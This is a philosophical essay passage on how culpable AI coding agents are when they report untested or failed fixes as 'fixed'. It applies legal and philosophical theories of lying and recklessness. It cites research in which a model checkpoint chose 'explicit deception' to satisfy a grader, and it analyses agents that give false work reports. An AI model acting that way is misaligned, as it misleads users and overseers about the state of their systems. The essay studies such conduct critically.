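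More than one motive could also produce this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

A transcript does occasionally show the motive for a particular act. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader would still fail it if the tests failed. It decided to make the promise and break it, and wrote, "This is explicit deception". The researchers chose this example because it was striking. Still, an investigator who found similar reasoning before a false work report would have direct evidence of an antisocial reason. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that the agent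 had no adequate reason for its flat claim and leave its motive open.

### When users have accepted the risk

The user's consent can also count in the agent's favour. Simons says that people often accept very small risks, and his example is a man who gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. The flight is no more dangerous than any other, so she may be glad of the ticket, and the gift might be justifiable despite his motive. By contrast, someone who walks around with a loaded gun strapped to her back may create no more risk than a careful driver, but the public is much less likely to accept that risk.

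People who use coding agents also accept some risk in return for a benefit. Suppose a user knows that 1% of an agent's reports are false. The user loses 1 unit on average by relying on a report and would lose 2 by testing the fix, so relying on the report is sensible. If a report then turns out to be false, the agent can fairly answer that the user had accepted that risk.

U can't give this answer. The user accepted an average risk of 1%, while U thinks this particular report is 70% likely to be false. If U doesn't disclose that it skipped the test, the user can't tell this report from the reliable ones.

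Publishing a higher average wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent tests nine of ten fixes, and 1% of its reports on those nine are false. The tenth fix is untested and has a 70% chance of failure. A user who relied on all ten reports would expect to lose 79 units, while testing all ten fixes would cost 20. If the agent disclosed which fix it hadn't tested, the user could test that one for 2 units and rely on the other nine at an expected cost of 9, for a total of 11 (assuming the user's own test catches any failure). A fully informed user would therefore have no reason to let the agent skip tests without saying so, even after accepting that it sometimes makes mistakes.

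A user can accept untested work more directly, for instance by telling the agent, "Don't run the tests, I'll do that tonight." The user then knows that the fix is untested, so the agent hides nothing by not mentioning it. Under the theory, justification depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that sincerely but wrongly thought it had this instruction would have the same justification, and an agent that was only half sure would have half as much. The instruction covers only the user's own losses. If the shop reopens before the tests, the bug could charge customers twice, and they never agreed to that risk.

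## Fourth step: compare the report with a lie told at the same stakes

The fair comparison for an unverified report is a matched lie, one with the same wording, listener, stakes and reasons. L, which saw its fix fail, told the matched lie for U's report if both agents had the same reasons for sending their messages. The agents then differ only in how likely each thought its message was to be false.

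### Equal stakes and equal reasons

Both agents could easily have told the user the truth. U could have added "not tested", and L could have written "still failing". If neither had any other reason to make an unqualified claim, the right side of Alexander and Ferzan's inequality is about zero. That leaves only the perceived expected harm, which is the agent's credence that its report is false multiplied by the stakes.

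| Version | Credence that the report is false | Score if the user stands to lose 100 | Share of L's score | Score if the user stands to lose 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.99 | 99 | 100% | 990 |
| U | 0.70 | 70 | 71% | 700 |
| G | 0.10 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| N | None formed | 0 | 0% | 0 |

N scores zero because it never thought about failure and so didn't believe it was imposing a risk.

The Code classifies L as knowledge and U as recklessness. The calculation has no such boundary between 0.70 and 0.99. An agent that was 98% sure its fix had failed would score 98, one unit less than L, whether or not a court called that "practically certain". Under the theory, U and L therefore differ only in degree, with U 29 units below L and 60 above G.

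An unverified report can be much less bad than a lie even when the agent thought failure likely, because "likely" covers every credence above 0.5. An agent whose credence in failure is 0.51 scores 51, about half as much as L, while an agent at 0.95 scores 95 and is nearly as culpable as the liar.

The scores rank the four agents, but they measure amounts of blame only if blame rises in proportion to perceived expected harm. If lies are disproportionately worse, as some people think, U deserves less than 71% of L's blame.

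### Different stakes

U can score as high as L if its user has more to lose. At stakes of about 141 units, U's score is 0.70 × 141, or roughly 99. At stakes of 1,000, it scores 700, about seven times L's score at stakes of 100. Even G, which thought its fix would probably work, scores higher than L once its user has more than 990 units to lose.

But these comparisons are with a lie about a smaller matter. The matched lie at stakes of 1,000 scores 990, and U's score is still 71% of that. Raising the stakes never makes an unverified report as bad as its matched lie. An unverified report about a bank's payment system is worse than a lie about a spelling mistake in a comment, but only because more is at stake at the bank.

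The score depends on the stakes the agent expected. Suppose L wrongly believes it is working on a practice copy of the payment system, where a false report would waste 5 units of a developer's time. Its score is then 0.99 × 5, or about 5. U works on the same code but knows that real customers use it, so it still scores 70.

Beliefs about the user matter in the same way. If L thinks there is only a 70% chance that the user will rely on its message, its score is 0.99 × 0.70 × 100 = 69.3. That is slightly below U's score if U assumes the user will rely on its message. An investigator who knows only how much each agent doubted its fix can't yet say which was more culpable.

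### Different reasons

Suppose both agents have a reason to make the flat claim, and the value of that reason doesn't depend on whether the fix works. For example, a form might offer only "fixed" and "not fixed", and a contract might pay the user for every item closed by noon. Subtracting the value of this shared reason from each agent's score gives the excess of perceived harm over reasons.

| Value of the shared reason | L's excess | U's excess | U's excess as a share of L's |
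|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (both want to embarrass the user) | 149 | 120 | 81% |
| 0 | 99 | 70 | 71% |
| 60 | 39 | 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 19 | None, so the report is justified | n/a |

The difference between the two perceived harms is 29 units in every row, but it matters more as the reason for acting gets better. When both agents act from spite, L is only slightly more culpable than U. But if both have a fairly good reason, it may excuse U almost entirely and still leave L substantially culpable.

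The order can also reverse if L and U have different reasons. Suppose L can reply only on a public issue tracker until the evening, and believes thieves are watching it for news of an open payment bug. L writes "fixed" to keep them away, and this protection is worth 60 units, so L's excess is 39. U sends the same message to look successful, a reason worth zero or less, so its excess is at least 70. U is therefore more culpable than L, even though L lied and U's report fell just short of a lie.

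Alexander and Ferzan sort reasons into grades and don't supply numbers like these, but the investigator doesn't need exact ones. At stakes of 100, U is worse than L if L's reason is better by more than 29 units, so the investigator only has to judge whether the difference is clearly larger or smaller than that.

### Reports that turn out to be true

On the risk-based theory, outcomes don't affect blame. If another developer had repaired the payment bug an hour before U sent its message, without U knowing, the message would have been true, but U's score would still be 70. Likewise, if a faulty test had led L to believe that a working fix had failed, L's report would have been true, but its score would still be 99.

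An evaluator who examines only false reports will therefore miss many culpable ones. Suppose 100 agents like U and 100 like G all judge their own chances correctly. Seventy reports from the agents like U will be false, and ten from the agents like G. The other thirty reports from the agents like U will be true, but each is as culpable as the seventy false ones.

Falsity is still useful as evidence. In this example, 70 of the 80 false reports came from agents like U, compared with only 30 of the 120 true ones, so a false report should raise an investigator's suspicion that the agent had serious doubts. But that inference works only if agents judge their own work well. If agents like G were overconfident and their fixes failed 70% of the time, the two groups would produce equal numbers of false reports, and an investigator could not use a report's falsity to tell which group it came from.

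### What the skipped check adds

On the risk-based theory, U's failure to run the test adds no blame of its own, because U exposes the user to the risk only when it sends the message.

Two other agents could also end up 70% sure that their fix has failed. One has no test available, and the other runs a test so unreliable that passing it doesn't change its estimate. If both then report "The payment bug is fixed", with no better reason than U had, all three score 70. Each could have told the user about its doubts. The test available to U matters to the comparison only because it might have changed U's credence and gave U one more easy way to avoid the risk.

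An agent might skip the test while intending to write "not tested" at the end. Alexander and Ferzan have an example that fits this agent. They say that even Superman is culpable if he fires a gun at someone and means to catch the bullet, because kryptonite might appear and stop him. Simons corrects them, arguing that by their own theory Superman is culpable only if he believes there is some chance of kryptonite. He isn't culpable if he is completely confident that he will catch the bullet, or if he never thinks of kryptonite.

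So an agent that is certain it will add the words is not culpable for skipping the test. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose track and send a flat report, skipping the test without making a note releases a risk of 0.10 × 0.70 × 100 = 7 units. If it later sends the flat report with its doubts still in mind, its score for that act is 70. The earlier 7 is not added, because that would count the same possible loss twice.

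### Two hundred reports at 5 percent

Suppose instead that an agent repairs 200 small faults without testing any of them, thinks each repair has a 5% chance of having failed, and reports each one separately as fixed. It believes each report. But if the failures are independent, the chance that all 200 reports are true is 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%. The agent can therefore be almost certain that it has told the user at least one falsehood, and it should expect about ten.

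It is hard to say whether this agent has knowingly reported something false. Simons uses the term "statistical knowledge" for a similar problem about harm. A company that puts up enough tall buildings can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of its sites, without knowing which worker or when. Simons doesn't equate this with knowing that a particular act will kill a particular person, and a company that takes proper care may not be culpable at all. If we treat the 200 reports the same way, the agent has statistical knowledge that some of them are false, but it doesn't know that any particular report is false.

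This answer depends heavily on how the agent words its message. Suppose it instead sends one report making a single claim, "All 200 faults are fixed," and is practically certain that the claim is false. By the usual definitions it has lied, even though its beliefs, its work and the user's likely losses are the same as before.

The risk-based theory gives the same total for either wording. If the user loses 100 units for each fault that remains, the perceived expected harm is 5 per repair and 1,000 for all 200. This total doesn't depend on whether the failures are independent. If the agent used one possibly defective tool for every repair, so that either all of them worked or none did, the chance of at least one falsehood would be only 5%, but the expected loss would still be 1,000.

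Near-certainty that some claim is false therefore doesn't by itself affect culpability in the theory. Suppose each repair had a 1% chance of failure and the agent made 1,000 of them. At least one would almost certainly fail, but testing them all would take 2,000 units to prevent an expected loss of 1,000. The agent would be justified in skipping the tests, much as a careful builder is justified in building. It should still mention that it skipped them, and one line would cover all 1,000. In the original case, tests would have taken 400 units and prevented an expected loss of 1,000, so skipping them wasn't justified.

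If we add the risks together, twenty of the reports at 5% score 100, slightly more than L's 99. But many people would still say that L did something worse than an agent that sent twenty reports it had good reason to believe.

Part of the answer may be that Alexander and Ferzan add up the risks of a single act. Sending twenty messages is twenty acts, each scoring 5, far below L's score. The inequality doesn't settle whether many slightly culpable acts can amount to one seriously culpable act. The rule for adding risks does apply directly to the single message about 200 repairs, which scores 1,000, about ten times L's score. That seems less strange for an agent that is sure its claim is false and expects ten faults to remain.

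### Whether U has already lied

U may itself be a liar, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of blame. On the standard definition, a speaker lies only if they believe what they say is false. If any credence above a half counts as belief, U believes its report is false and has lied, but it hasn't lied if belief requires near certainty.

Another widely accepted definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Arnold Isenberg, requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement and intends someone else to believe it. U doesn't believe the bug is fixed, so if it intends the user to believe this, it has lied by this definition too.

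Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* compares several ways of deciding whether a statement is a lie, using the example of George, a political leader who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he is lying on any view. If he thinks it probably has them, his flat statement is inaccurate and perhaps misleading, because he sounds surer than he is, but it isn't a lie. The disputed cases are those in which he thinks the statement is probably false but isn't certain.

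Carson offered two conditions for these cases. Under the stronger one, George is insincere if he believes his statement is false or probably false. Marsili supposes for the sake of argument that "probably" means a credence of 0.75. A speaker at 0.70 or 0.60 would then not count as insincere, although the difference from 0.75 seems unimportant. U, at 0.70, would fall just short of the threshold.

Carson's weaker condition requires only that the speaker doesn't believe the statement is true. It easily covers U, but it also covers someone who has no opinion about whether a statement is true and makes it because it is convenient. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call this bullshit. Marsili thinks such a statement is better described as misleading than as a lie. An agent that writes "fixed" as a stock phrase, without any view about whether the bug is fixed, would be bullshitting in this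 sense, and some versions of N are like this.

Marsili's own condition, which falls between Carson's two, is that the speaker is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Under this condition, U is a liar and G is not.

Carson's full definition has two further requirements, according to the philosopher James Edwin Mahon's review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception*. The statement must be false, and the speaker must warrant its truth, meaning promise or guarantee it, explicitly or implicitly. U's report meets the first requirement only because the bug is still there. If another developer had repaired the bug in time, U wouldn't have lied by Carson's definition, but U would have been just as culpable under the risk-based theory. An unqualified "fixed" normally meets the second requirement, while "fixed, not tested" gives a much weaker guarantee.

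Carson doesn't require an intention to deceive, which makes it easier to count U as a liar, because U may sincerely hope that the fix works and that the user's belief will turn out to be true. Carson's later chapter, *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, sets out what he thinks every reasonable definition has in common. A liar must at least say something they believe is false or don't believe is true. A statement is certainly a lie if it is false, the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive, and the context assures the listener that it is true.

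U meets the minimum but may not meet the full set, because 0.70 may fall short of belief and U may not intend to deceive. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether U lied. G doesn't meet even the minimum, assuming 90% confidence counts as believing the bug is fixed.

### Krauss's account of lying as imposing a risk

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, gives an account of lying very close to the risk-based theory. Krauss argues that when liars are blameworthy, it is partly because they impose a risk on the listener. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, and a liar expects to make the listener's beliefs less accurate. The surer the liar is that a statement is false, the greater the expected damage and the blame.

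In Krauss's example, a speaker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and says it won't rain. This may not be enough for the speaker to believe it will rain, so the standard definition may not count the statement as a lie. But the statement is wrong for the same reason a lie is wrong, only to a lesser degree. Krauss compares the standard definition to a law that counts taking $100 as theft but not taking $40. Such a law might be convenient for the police, but it wouldn't mark any important moral difference.

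Krauss therefore replaces the requirement of belief with a "worse-off requirement", under which a speaker lies only if they expect a listener who trusts them to end up with a less accurate credence than before. Whether a speaker meets this requirement depends on what the listener already thinks, as well as on what the speaker thinks.

To apply it to the payment bug, suppose the user starts out undecided, with a credence of 0.50 that the bug is fixed, and the report raises this to 0.95. Krauss doesn't choose a particular measure of accuracy. A common one squares the distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. With that measure, the damage an agent expects is

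**(user's new credence − agent's credence)² − (user's old credence − agent's credence)²**

Each credence here is a credence that the bug is fixed, so L's is 0.01, U's is 0.30 and G's is 0.90.

- **L** expects damage of 0.94² − 0.49² = 0.64.
- **U** expects damage of 0.65² − 0.20² = 0.38.
- **G** expects damage of 0.05² − 0.40² = −0.16, which is an improvement.

L and U meet Krauss's requirement for lying, but G doesn't. U's expected damage is about 59% of L's, a larger gap than the one in perceived expected harm. The two measures can differ because expected damage is damage to the user's beliefs, while perceived expected harm is based on what the user stands to lose by acting on them.

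G's result changes if the user was already 90% confident that the bug was fixed and G's report raises this to 99%. From G's point of view, the user's credence was exactly right before the report and is too high after it, so the expected damage is positive, though only 0.008. G then satisfies the worse-off requirement, even though it believes what it says.

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, uses a case like this against Krauss. The speaker and the listener both have a credence of 0.8 in some claim, and the speaker asserts it, expecting to make the listener slightly surer. The speaker is trying to tell the truth, but Krauss has to explain any blame in the same way as for a liar. Benton thinks an adequate account should distinguish the two speakers, because asserting what you think is very probably false is worse than asserting something you are undecided about, which is in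 turn worse than asserting something you are confident of.

This is a good objection to Krauss's account of what makes lying distinctive, but a weaker one to the idea that blame follows risk. Alexander and Ferzan aren't trying to define lying, so they can say that G told no lie but is still slightly culpable, because it took a one-in-ten chance with 100 units of the user's money and could have told the user so. Their theory also preserves Benton's ordering at equal stakes, with L more culpable than an undecided agent and an undecided agent more culpable than G.

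Another of Benton's cases causes the risk-based theory more trouble. A speaker is certain that a claim is false and asserts it to someone who is already certain that it is true. The listener's credence can't rise, so there is no expected damage, but this is clearly a lie. Now suppose L sends its message to a user who is already certain that the bug is fixed. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili points out that such a lie still gives the listener a further reason to keep a false belief. If L thinks the user might otherwise have checked, its message releases a risk. But if L is sure that the user would have relied on the fix whatever it wrote, the message adds nothing to the expected harm, and the lie itself is not culpable under the theory.

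### The verdicts side by side

The accounts agree about L in the original example and mostly agree about G. They disagree about U and about an agent with no opinion.

| Account | What the speaker must think | Has U lied? | Has G lied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition | The statement is false | Only if 0.70 is enough for belief | No |
| Carson, stronger condition | It is false or probably false | Yes, if 0.70 counts as "probably" and the bug is still there | No |
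| Carson, weaker condition | Not that it is true | Yes | No |
| Marsili | It is more likely false than true | Yes | No |
| Krauss | A trusting listener will end up with a less accurate credence | Yes, if the user was undecided | Only if the user was already confident |

*Lying more or less* distinguishes categorical lies, in which the speaker outright believes that the statement is false, from partial lies, in which the speaker is only more certain that it is false than that it is true. L's report is a categorical lie and U's is a partial lie. Partial lies are easier to deny. For example, when the user complains, U can truthfully say "I thought it might work", since it gave the fix a 30% chance of working.

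Jung proposes measuring the degree of lying by the gap between how strongly a speaker asserts something and how strongly the speaker believes it. If a flat "fixed" counts as an assertion of full strength, L scores 0.99, U 0.70 and G 0.10, which are their risk-based scores divided by 100. Wording can change these scores, because phrases such as "I think" weaken an assertion and "definitely" or "I swear" strengthen it. If a flat "fixed" has a strength of only 0.9, G has no gap unless it writes "definitely fixed". Stakes don't affect Jung's measure. U's degree of lying is the same whether its user could lose 100 units or 1,000, although under Alexander and Ferzan's theory U is ten times as culpable in the second case.

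Marsili argues that defining a lie and explaining what is wrong with it are separate tasks, so even a definition that makes U a liar doesn't make U as bad as L. In Marsili's view, a typical liar is to blame both for breaking a norm of sincerity and for imposing a risk of false belief on the listener. U and L do both, but L breaks the norm more severely. G imposes some of that risk without breaking the norm. Alexander and Ferzan's inequality counts the risk to the user but has no separate term for insincerity.

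## Fifth step: test the verdict against the case for lying being worse in kind

By the calculation so far, U deserves about 71% as much blame as L. U reported success without testing its fix, which it thought was 70% likely to fail, while L reported success after seeing its fix fail. Many people would reject this comparison because they think lying is a different and worse kind of wrong, and that taking risks with the truth never amounts to it. Most of the arguments for their view are about killing, but we can try them out on the payment bug.

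### Two shooters who both want a death

Simons imagines two people who want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range and thinks he has a 99% chance of succeeding. Kim has only one bullet and fires from across the room because she wants more of a challenge. She thinks her chance is 30%. Simons doubts that Kim is significantly less culpable than Larry. If he is right, the probability of a harm hardly affects culpability once a person aims at that harm, and purpose is more than just another bad reason for taking a risk.

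Alexander and Ferzan's inequality doesn't easily give this result, because it discounts each reason by the chance that the act will serve it. Suppose the death counts as 100 units and wanting it adds 500. Larry then scores 0.99 × 600 = 594 and Kim scores 0.30 × 600 = 180. Kim comes out about 30% as culpable as Larry, however much weight we give to malice.

Alexander and Ferzan could count the malice in full whatever the odds. Larry would then score 599 and Kim 530, which is close to Simons's verdict. But the malice of Franklin, who strolls through a crowd hoping someone will bump into him and get hurt, would also count in full. He would be nearly as culpable as a man who deliberately knocks someone down.

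Kim's case isn't a clean test either, because she shoots from a distance for fun, and that further bad reason may make up for some of the difference in risk. In a cleaner case, Kim has the same motive as Larry and can't get any closer. Many people would still think the two about equally bad, but most would probably blame her less if her chance of hitting her target were one in a million. Probability therefore seems to matter even when people aim at harm, but less than the inequality implies.

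Kim and Larry correspond to versions of U and L that both want the payments to fail and the user to lose the 100 units. Simons's argument would bring those two agents closer in culpability, since one would be 70% sure of success and the other 99%. In the original example, neither agent wants the loss, so the argument doesn't affect them. It would separate them only if L wanted the user to lose money and U didn't, and Alexander and Ferzan would already count that motive against L.

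They accept a similar distinction for circumstances. Simons notes that they consider a person more culpable for acting because a wrong-making fact holds than for acting while merely aware of it. In a work report, that fact is the report's falsity. An agent that wrote "fixed" because the bug was still there, perhaps so that someone could exploit it, would be more culpable than L, which wrote "fixed" despite knowing the bug was still there.

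### One pedestrian for five passengers

Simons also takes a case from the legal scholar Leo Katz in which no one wants the harm. A driver is speeding to hospital. In one version, the driver knowingly kills a pedestrian to save five passengers. In the other, the driver creates a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. In both versions, the expected number of lives saved is five times the expected number lost, but knowingly killing the pedestrian seems harder to justify. Simons concludes that knowingly causing a death is disproportionately worse than risking one, and that knowledge and recklessness differ in kind.

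The inequality does not support this judgment. If anything, it favours the knowing driver, who saves four lives on balance, while the other driver saves an expected 0.8.

We can build the same pair from work reports. One agent sends a false report that it is certain will cost a user 100 units, to save five other users 100 units each. Another sends a report with a 20% chance of costing a user 100 units, to save one other user 100. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by 400 units in the first case and 80 in the second. Someone persuaded by the driving example would still say that the first agent did something worse, because it sacrificed a user.

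The driving example may be persuasive partly because it differs from L and U. Unlike a dead pedestrian, a user who has lost 100 units of money can be compensated. The way a risk is spread may also matter. Alexander and Ferzan discuss a tunnel whose benefits justify the statistical loss of several lives. They ask whether those benefits would also justify killing Sam, who lives nearby and has a rare condition that makes the drilling fatal to him. Perhaps some risks are acceptable only if many people share them, but L and U both place the whole risk on one user.

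Even so, blame might rise faster than probability. The table below gives three possibilities. Simons doesn't propose a formula, so the square and the cube are only illustrations. G is the agent that did not test its fix but thought it would probably work.

| How blame rises with the agent's credence that its report is false | U's share of L's blame | G's share of L's blame |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the credence | 71% | 10% |
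| With its square | 50% | 1% |
| With its cube | 35% | 0.1% |

The order of the agents stays the same and U moves further from L, but this is still a difference of degree. A difference in kind would require a jump somewhere near certainty, and it is hard to say where. If the jump came at 0.95, agents at 0.94 and 0.96 would have done different kinds of wrong despite having almost the same doubts.

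The example also compares certainty with a 20% risk, and a 20% risk is closer to G's position than to U's. If the second driver had thought the pedestrian 70% likely to die and had been trying to save three or four passengers, the two drivers would probably seem much more alike.

Simons's case of Kim and Larry suggests that probability matters less than Alexander and Ferzan think, while his case of the drivers suggests that near-certainty matters more. Both could be right if probability counts differently when someone aims at harm. Since neither L nor U aims at the user's loss, the drivers' case is the better guide, and it gives us some reason to put U's share of the blame below 71%.

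### Whether a lie attacks the listener's judgment

Duff distinguishes attacks from endangerment. An attacker aims at harm and has failed if the victim escapes it. Someone who endangers others exposes them to harm without aiming at it, and can achieve their aim without anyone getting hurt. For example, a man who throws a brick at his neighbour attacks him, while a builder who tosses bricks off a roof without looking endangers the people below.

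A lie seems to be an attack on the listener's judgment. L has seen the fix fail and tries to make the user believe it worked, while U only risks giving the user a false belief. If that is right, L differs from U as the man with the brick differs from the builder, and comparing their probabilities leaves out the most important fact about them.

However, L doesn't clearly meet Duff's test for an attack. Suppose the test L ran was faulty and the bug was in fact gone. The user would have a true belief, and L would still have succeeded in looking as though it had finished the job. Like U, L needs the user to believe that the bug is fixed but doesn't need that belief to be false.

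A critic could reply that this excuses too many people. Antill's *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law* discusses someone who pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The pusher needs the man's body to stop the trolley and has no separate wish for him to die. But if the man got away, the pusher would have to drag him back to the tracks, whereas someone who had only diverted the trolley towards him would be relieved to see him escape. On this view, the harm is intentional because the pusher is committed to bringing it about.

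An investigator can look for a similar commitment in an agent. Suppose the user answers, "I'll run the test myself before we reopen." An agent committed to the deception has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by claiming that it has already run the test, while an agent without that commitment can let the user go ahead. Greenblatt's agents readily admitted gaps when he asked, which suggests that they weren't committed to keeping him deceived, though a model might also admit a gap because the question reveals what the user suspects.

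This way of looking for an attack doesn't reliably separate L from U. L might admit the failure at once, while U, if it badly wanted to look successful, might talk the user out of testing. U would then seem more like the attacker, although it was less sure that the bug remained.

### Lies that do no harm

Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant think that a lie can wrong the listener without harming them. A lie works only if the listener doesn't know about it, so they can't agree to it or refuse. The liar manages what the listener believes instead of giving them what they need to judge for themselves.

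Suppose L knows that another team will replace the whole payment system tonight, before anyone uses it. L has seen its fix fail and still writes, "The payment bug is fixed." L expects no loss to the user, so under the risk-based theory its score is zero and its report isn't culpable. Many people would still say that L has wronged the user.

Alexander and Ferzan could answer that a false belief is itself a harm. They count risks to any interest that the law protects, and a user might have a protected interest in not being wrong about their own system. If we value this interest at 20 units, L's score in the original example rises to 0.99 × 120, or about 119, and U's rises to 0.70 × 120, or 84. When the system is about to be replaced, L scores about 20 and U scores 14. The otherwise harmless lie is now culpable, but U is still about 71% as culpable as L.

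A Kantian would say that this misidentifies what is wrong with L's report, which is that L said something it believed to be false, whether or not the user ended up with a false belief. We could represent this by adding a fixed 20 units for insincerity to L's score but not to U's. L would then score 119 in the original example and U would score 70, or 59% of L's blame. If the user stood to lose nothing, L would score 20 and U would score zero. This would be a difference in kind, because L would have done a wrong that U hadn't.

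But U has probably done something of this sort too. Its flat report also works only because the user doesn't know that U skipped the test and that U expects the fix to fail. The user had no more chance to agree to U's gamble than to L's lie. U is unsure whether the bug is still there, but it knows that it is unsure. If "fixed" gives the user the impression that U is confident, U is in a position to know that this impression is false.

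L states a falsehood outright, while U creates the false impression by implication, which many people think is less bad. The Kantian argument may therefore count U as less bad than L, but it still places U much closer to L than to an agent that writes "Fixed, not tested". G is in a better position than U because it really is confident, though the user may wrongly infer that it ran the test.

If honesty is a constraint on how we may treat people, a good reason might not remove all the blame for breaking it. Suppose L lies on the public issue tracker to keep thieves away, as before, but the protection is now worth 150 units. The report is justified under the inequality because 150 is more than 99. Simons points to a passage where Alexander and Ferzan are less sure about cases like this. They call breaking a moral constraint "the epitome of insufficient concern", but wonder whether someone who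 breaks one for a very good result deserves both blame and praise. Simons finds this troubling because they seem to let the community's reaction, which might be vengeful or badly thought out, help decide whether the act showed insufficient concern.

### Reluctant liars and callous gamblers

The arguments so far are meant to show that L is worse than the calculation suggests. Antill, however, argues that the usual ranking of mental states often gets the order of people's culpability wrong, and that a purposeful wrongdoer can be less culpable than a reckless one.

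Ferzan herself defended the ranking in a 2002 article. In the passage Antill quotes, she says that a purposeful person aims at the wrong and a knowing person tolerates it. A reckless person is uncertain, so doesn't choose the wrong in the same way. Antill restates the argument in terms of the weight people give to harm. Everyone should treat harm to others as a strong reason against acting. Callous people give it no weight, but people who aim at harm treat it as a reason in favour, which is a worse mistake.

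Antill replies that this describes only people who want the harm for its own sake. Someone who causes harm as a means to something else may count it heavily against the plan. His main example is women who killed abusive partners because they saw no other way to escape. Many had first tried the police, shelters or relatives. Antill says that people like them have "avoidance commitments", meaning that they would take a less harmful route if they had one, even if it left them somewhat worse off. In an earlier article, he describes a landlord who knows there is a 5% chance that a tenant will die because of an old fire alarm system, and doesn't replace it because of the expense. Although the landlord is only reckless and the women killed on purpose, the landlord is willing to risk a life to save money.

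He gives a simpler example with three drivers:

- One thinks there is a 50% chance that she is speeding, has no strong reason to hurry and doesn't care about the danger.
- Another also thinks the chance is 50%, but she is late to relieve her child's babysitter.
- The last is late for the babysitter too, and speeds on purpose.

If getting home to the babysitter is more than twice as strong a reason as the careless driver's, Antill ranks the careless driver as most culpable and the driver who takes a 50% risk to get home to the babysitter as least culpable. The Code would rank the purposeful driver as worst and treat the other two alike.

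This ranking comes from dividing the strength of a person's reason by the probability of harm. The result is the most weight they can have given to the harm, since any more would have stopped them. Suppose L lies to protect the user from thieves, a reason worth 60 units, while U makes its flat claim to gain 2 units from looking successful. L may have valued the user's possible loss of 100 units at as much as 60 ÷ 0.99, or about 61. U can't have valued it at more than 2 ÷ 0.70, or about 3. So L may have cared about the user roughly twenty times as much as U did, even though L lied.

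Alexander and Ferzan would also consider U worse in this case, but they could disagree with Antill when both agents have weak reasons. Suppose L's reason is worth 10 units and U's is worth 2. The perceived harm exceeds the reason by 89 units for L and 68 for U, so L is more culpable under the risk-based theory. On Antill's calculation, L may have valued the user's loss at up to 10 units and U at no more than 3, so U may be the worse of the two. The risk-based theory measures how much harm the agent was willing to risk beyond what its reasons justified, while Antill is interested in how little weight the agent gave the other person's interests. But his figures are only upper limits, and L may not have cared about the user at all.

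None of this helps U when it is compared with its matched lie, because both agents have the same reasons. Antill accepts that when two people have the same reasons, the one who is certain of causing harm must have given it less weight than the one who only risked it. His argument is more useful against an investigator who wants to rank every liar as more culpable than every agent that merely had doubts. The investigator should first check for signs that the liar was reluctant, such as asking for more time or looking for a private way to reply. In the original example, neither L nor U was reluctant, since each could have told the truth in two words.

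### How much less regard L shows than U

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe also bases culpability on a lack of regard for other people, and measures it with a model of expected utility. He asks how much weight an actor must have given to other people's interests, compared with their own, for the act to have seemed worthwhile. A weight of 1 means the actor cared about others as much as about themselves, and 0 means they didn't care about others at all.

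Let **B** be what the agent gains from its flat report, **H** the harm to the user if the report is false, **p** the agent's credence that it is false, and **s** the weight it gives to the user's interests. The agent sends the report only if B is greater than s × p × H, which means that

**s < B ÷ (p × H)**

This sets an upper limit on the agent's regard for the user, but its actual regard might be far lower. Sarch (2017) explains in *Who Cares What You Think?* that Yaffe handles this with a "principle of lenity", under which we should assume that a wrongdoer is as much like a law-abiding person as their conduct allows. For an agent, this means treating its regard as just below the limit.

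| Agent's gain from the flat report | Ceiling for L | Ceiling for U | Ceiling for U if it avoided a free test so as not to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 units | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 60 units | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

At every level of gain, L's ceiling is lower than U's, so the model supports the usual ranking of knowledge above recklessness. But if the gain is small, the two ceilings are nearly equal. With a gain of 2 units, L falls short of equal regard by 0.98 and U by 0.97. If blame depends on this shortfall, U deserves about 99% of L's blame, much more than the 71% that the risk-based theory gives. An agent that won't add two words to spare the user a 70% chance of losing 100 units can hardly care about the user. With a gain of 60 units, the shortfalls are 0.39 and 0.14, and U's share drops to 36%.

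Awkwardly, a larger gain raises the ceiling in this model, so an agent that lies for a private advantage worth 60 units looks less culpable than one that lies for an advantage worth 2. We could avoid this by not counting gains that deserve no weight. But if the gain is zero, the ceiling is zero for L, U and even G, and the model no longer ranks them.

The last column of the table concerns a version of U that couldn't bring itself to write "fixed" after seeing a test fail, and skips the test for that reason. Suppose the test is free and perfectly reliable. If the agent runs it, it has a 1 − p chance of getting its gain and no chance of harming the user. It therefore skips the test only if

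**B − s × p × H > B × (1 − p)**

This simplifies to s < B ÷ H. The probability cancels out, so U shows as little regard as an agent that is certain the bug remains. U's perceived expected harm stays at 70 on the risk-based theory, but Yaffe's calculation gives U the same result as the liar.

The result is weaker if the test takes effort, because the agent may have skipped it to save that effort. At a gain of 20 units, a test that takes 2 units of effort raises the ceiling from 0.20 to about 0.23, still below the 0.29 for an ordinary U. At a gain of only 2 units, the effort is enough to explain why U skipped the test, and we can't infer anything worse.

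Sarch himself asks what it takes for an act to "manifest" a lack of regard. He argues that the criminal law doesn't hold people culpable for bad attitudes they don't show in what they do. If someone wants to kill an enemy but accepts a bribe to beat him up instead, his willingness to kill doesn't make him guilty of murder. In another of Sarch's examples, Jack and Jill each use software to take a total of $500 from many bank accounts, a fraction of a cent at a time. Jack thinks of it as a harmless prank, while Jill hates her victims and would do them far greater harm if she could. Sarch considers the two acts roughly equally culpable, because Jill's act doesn't manifest all of her ill will.

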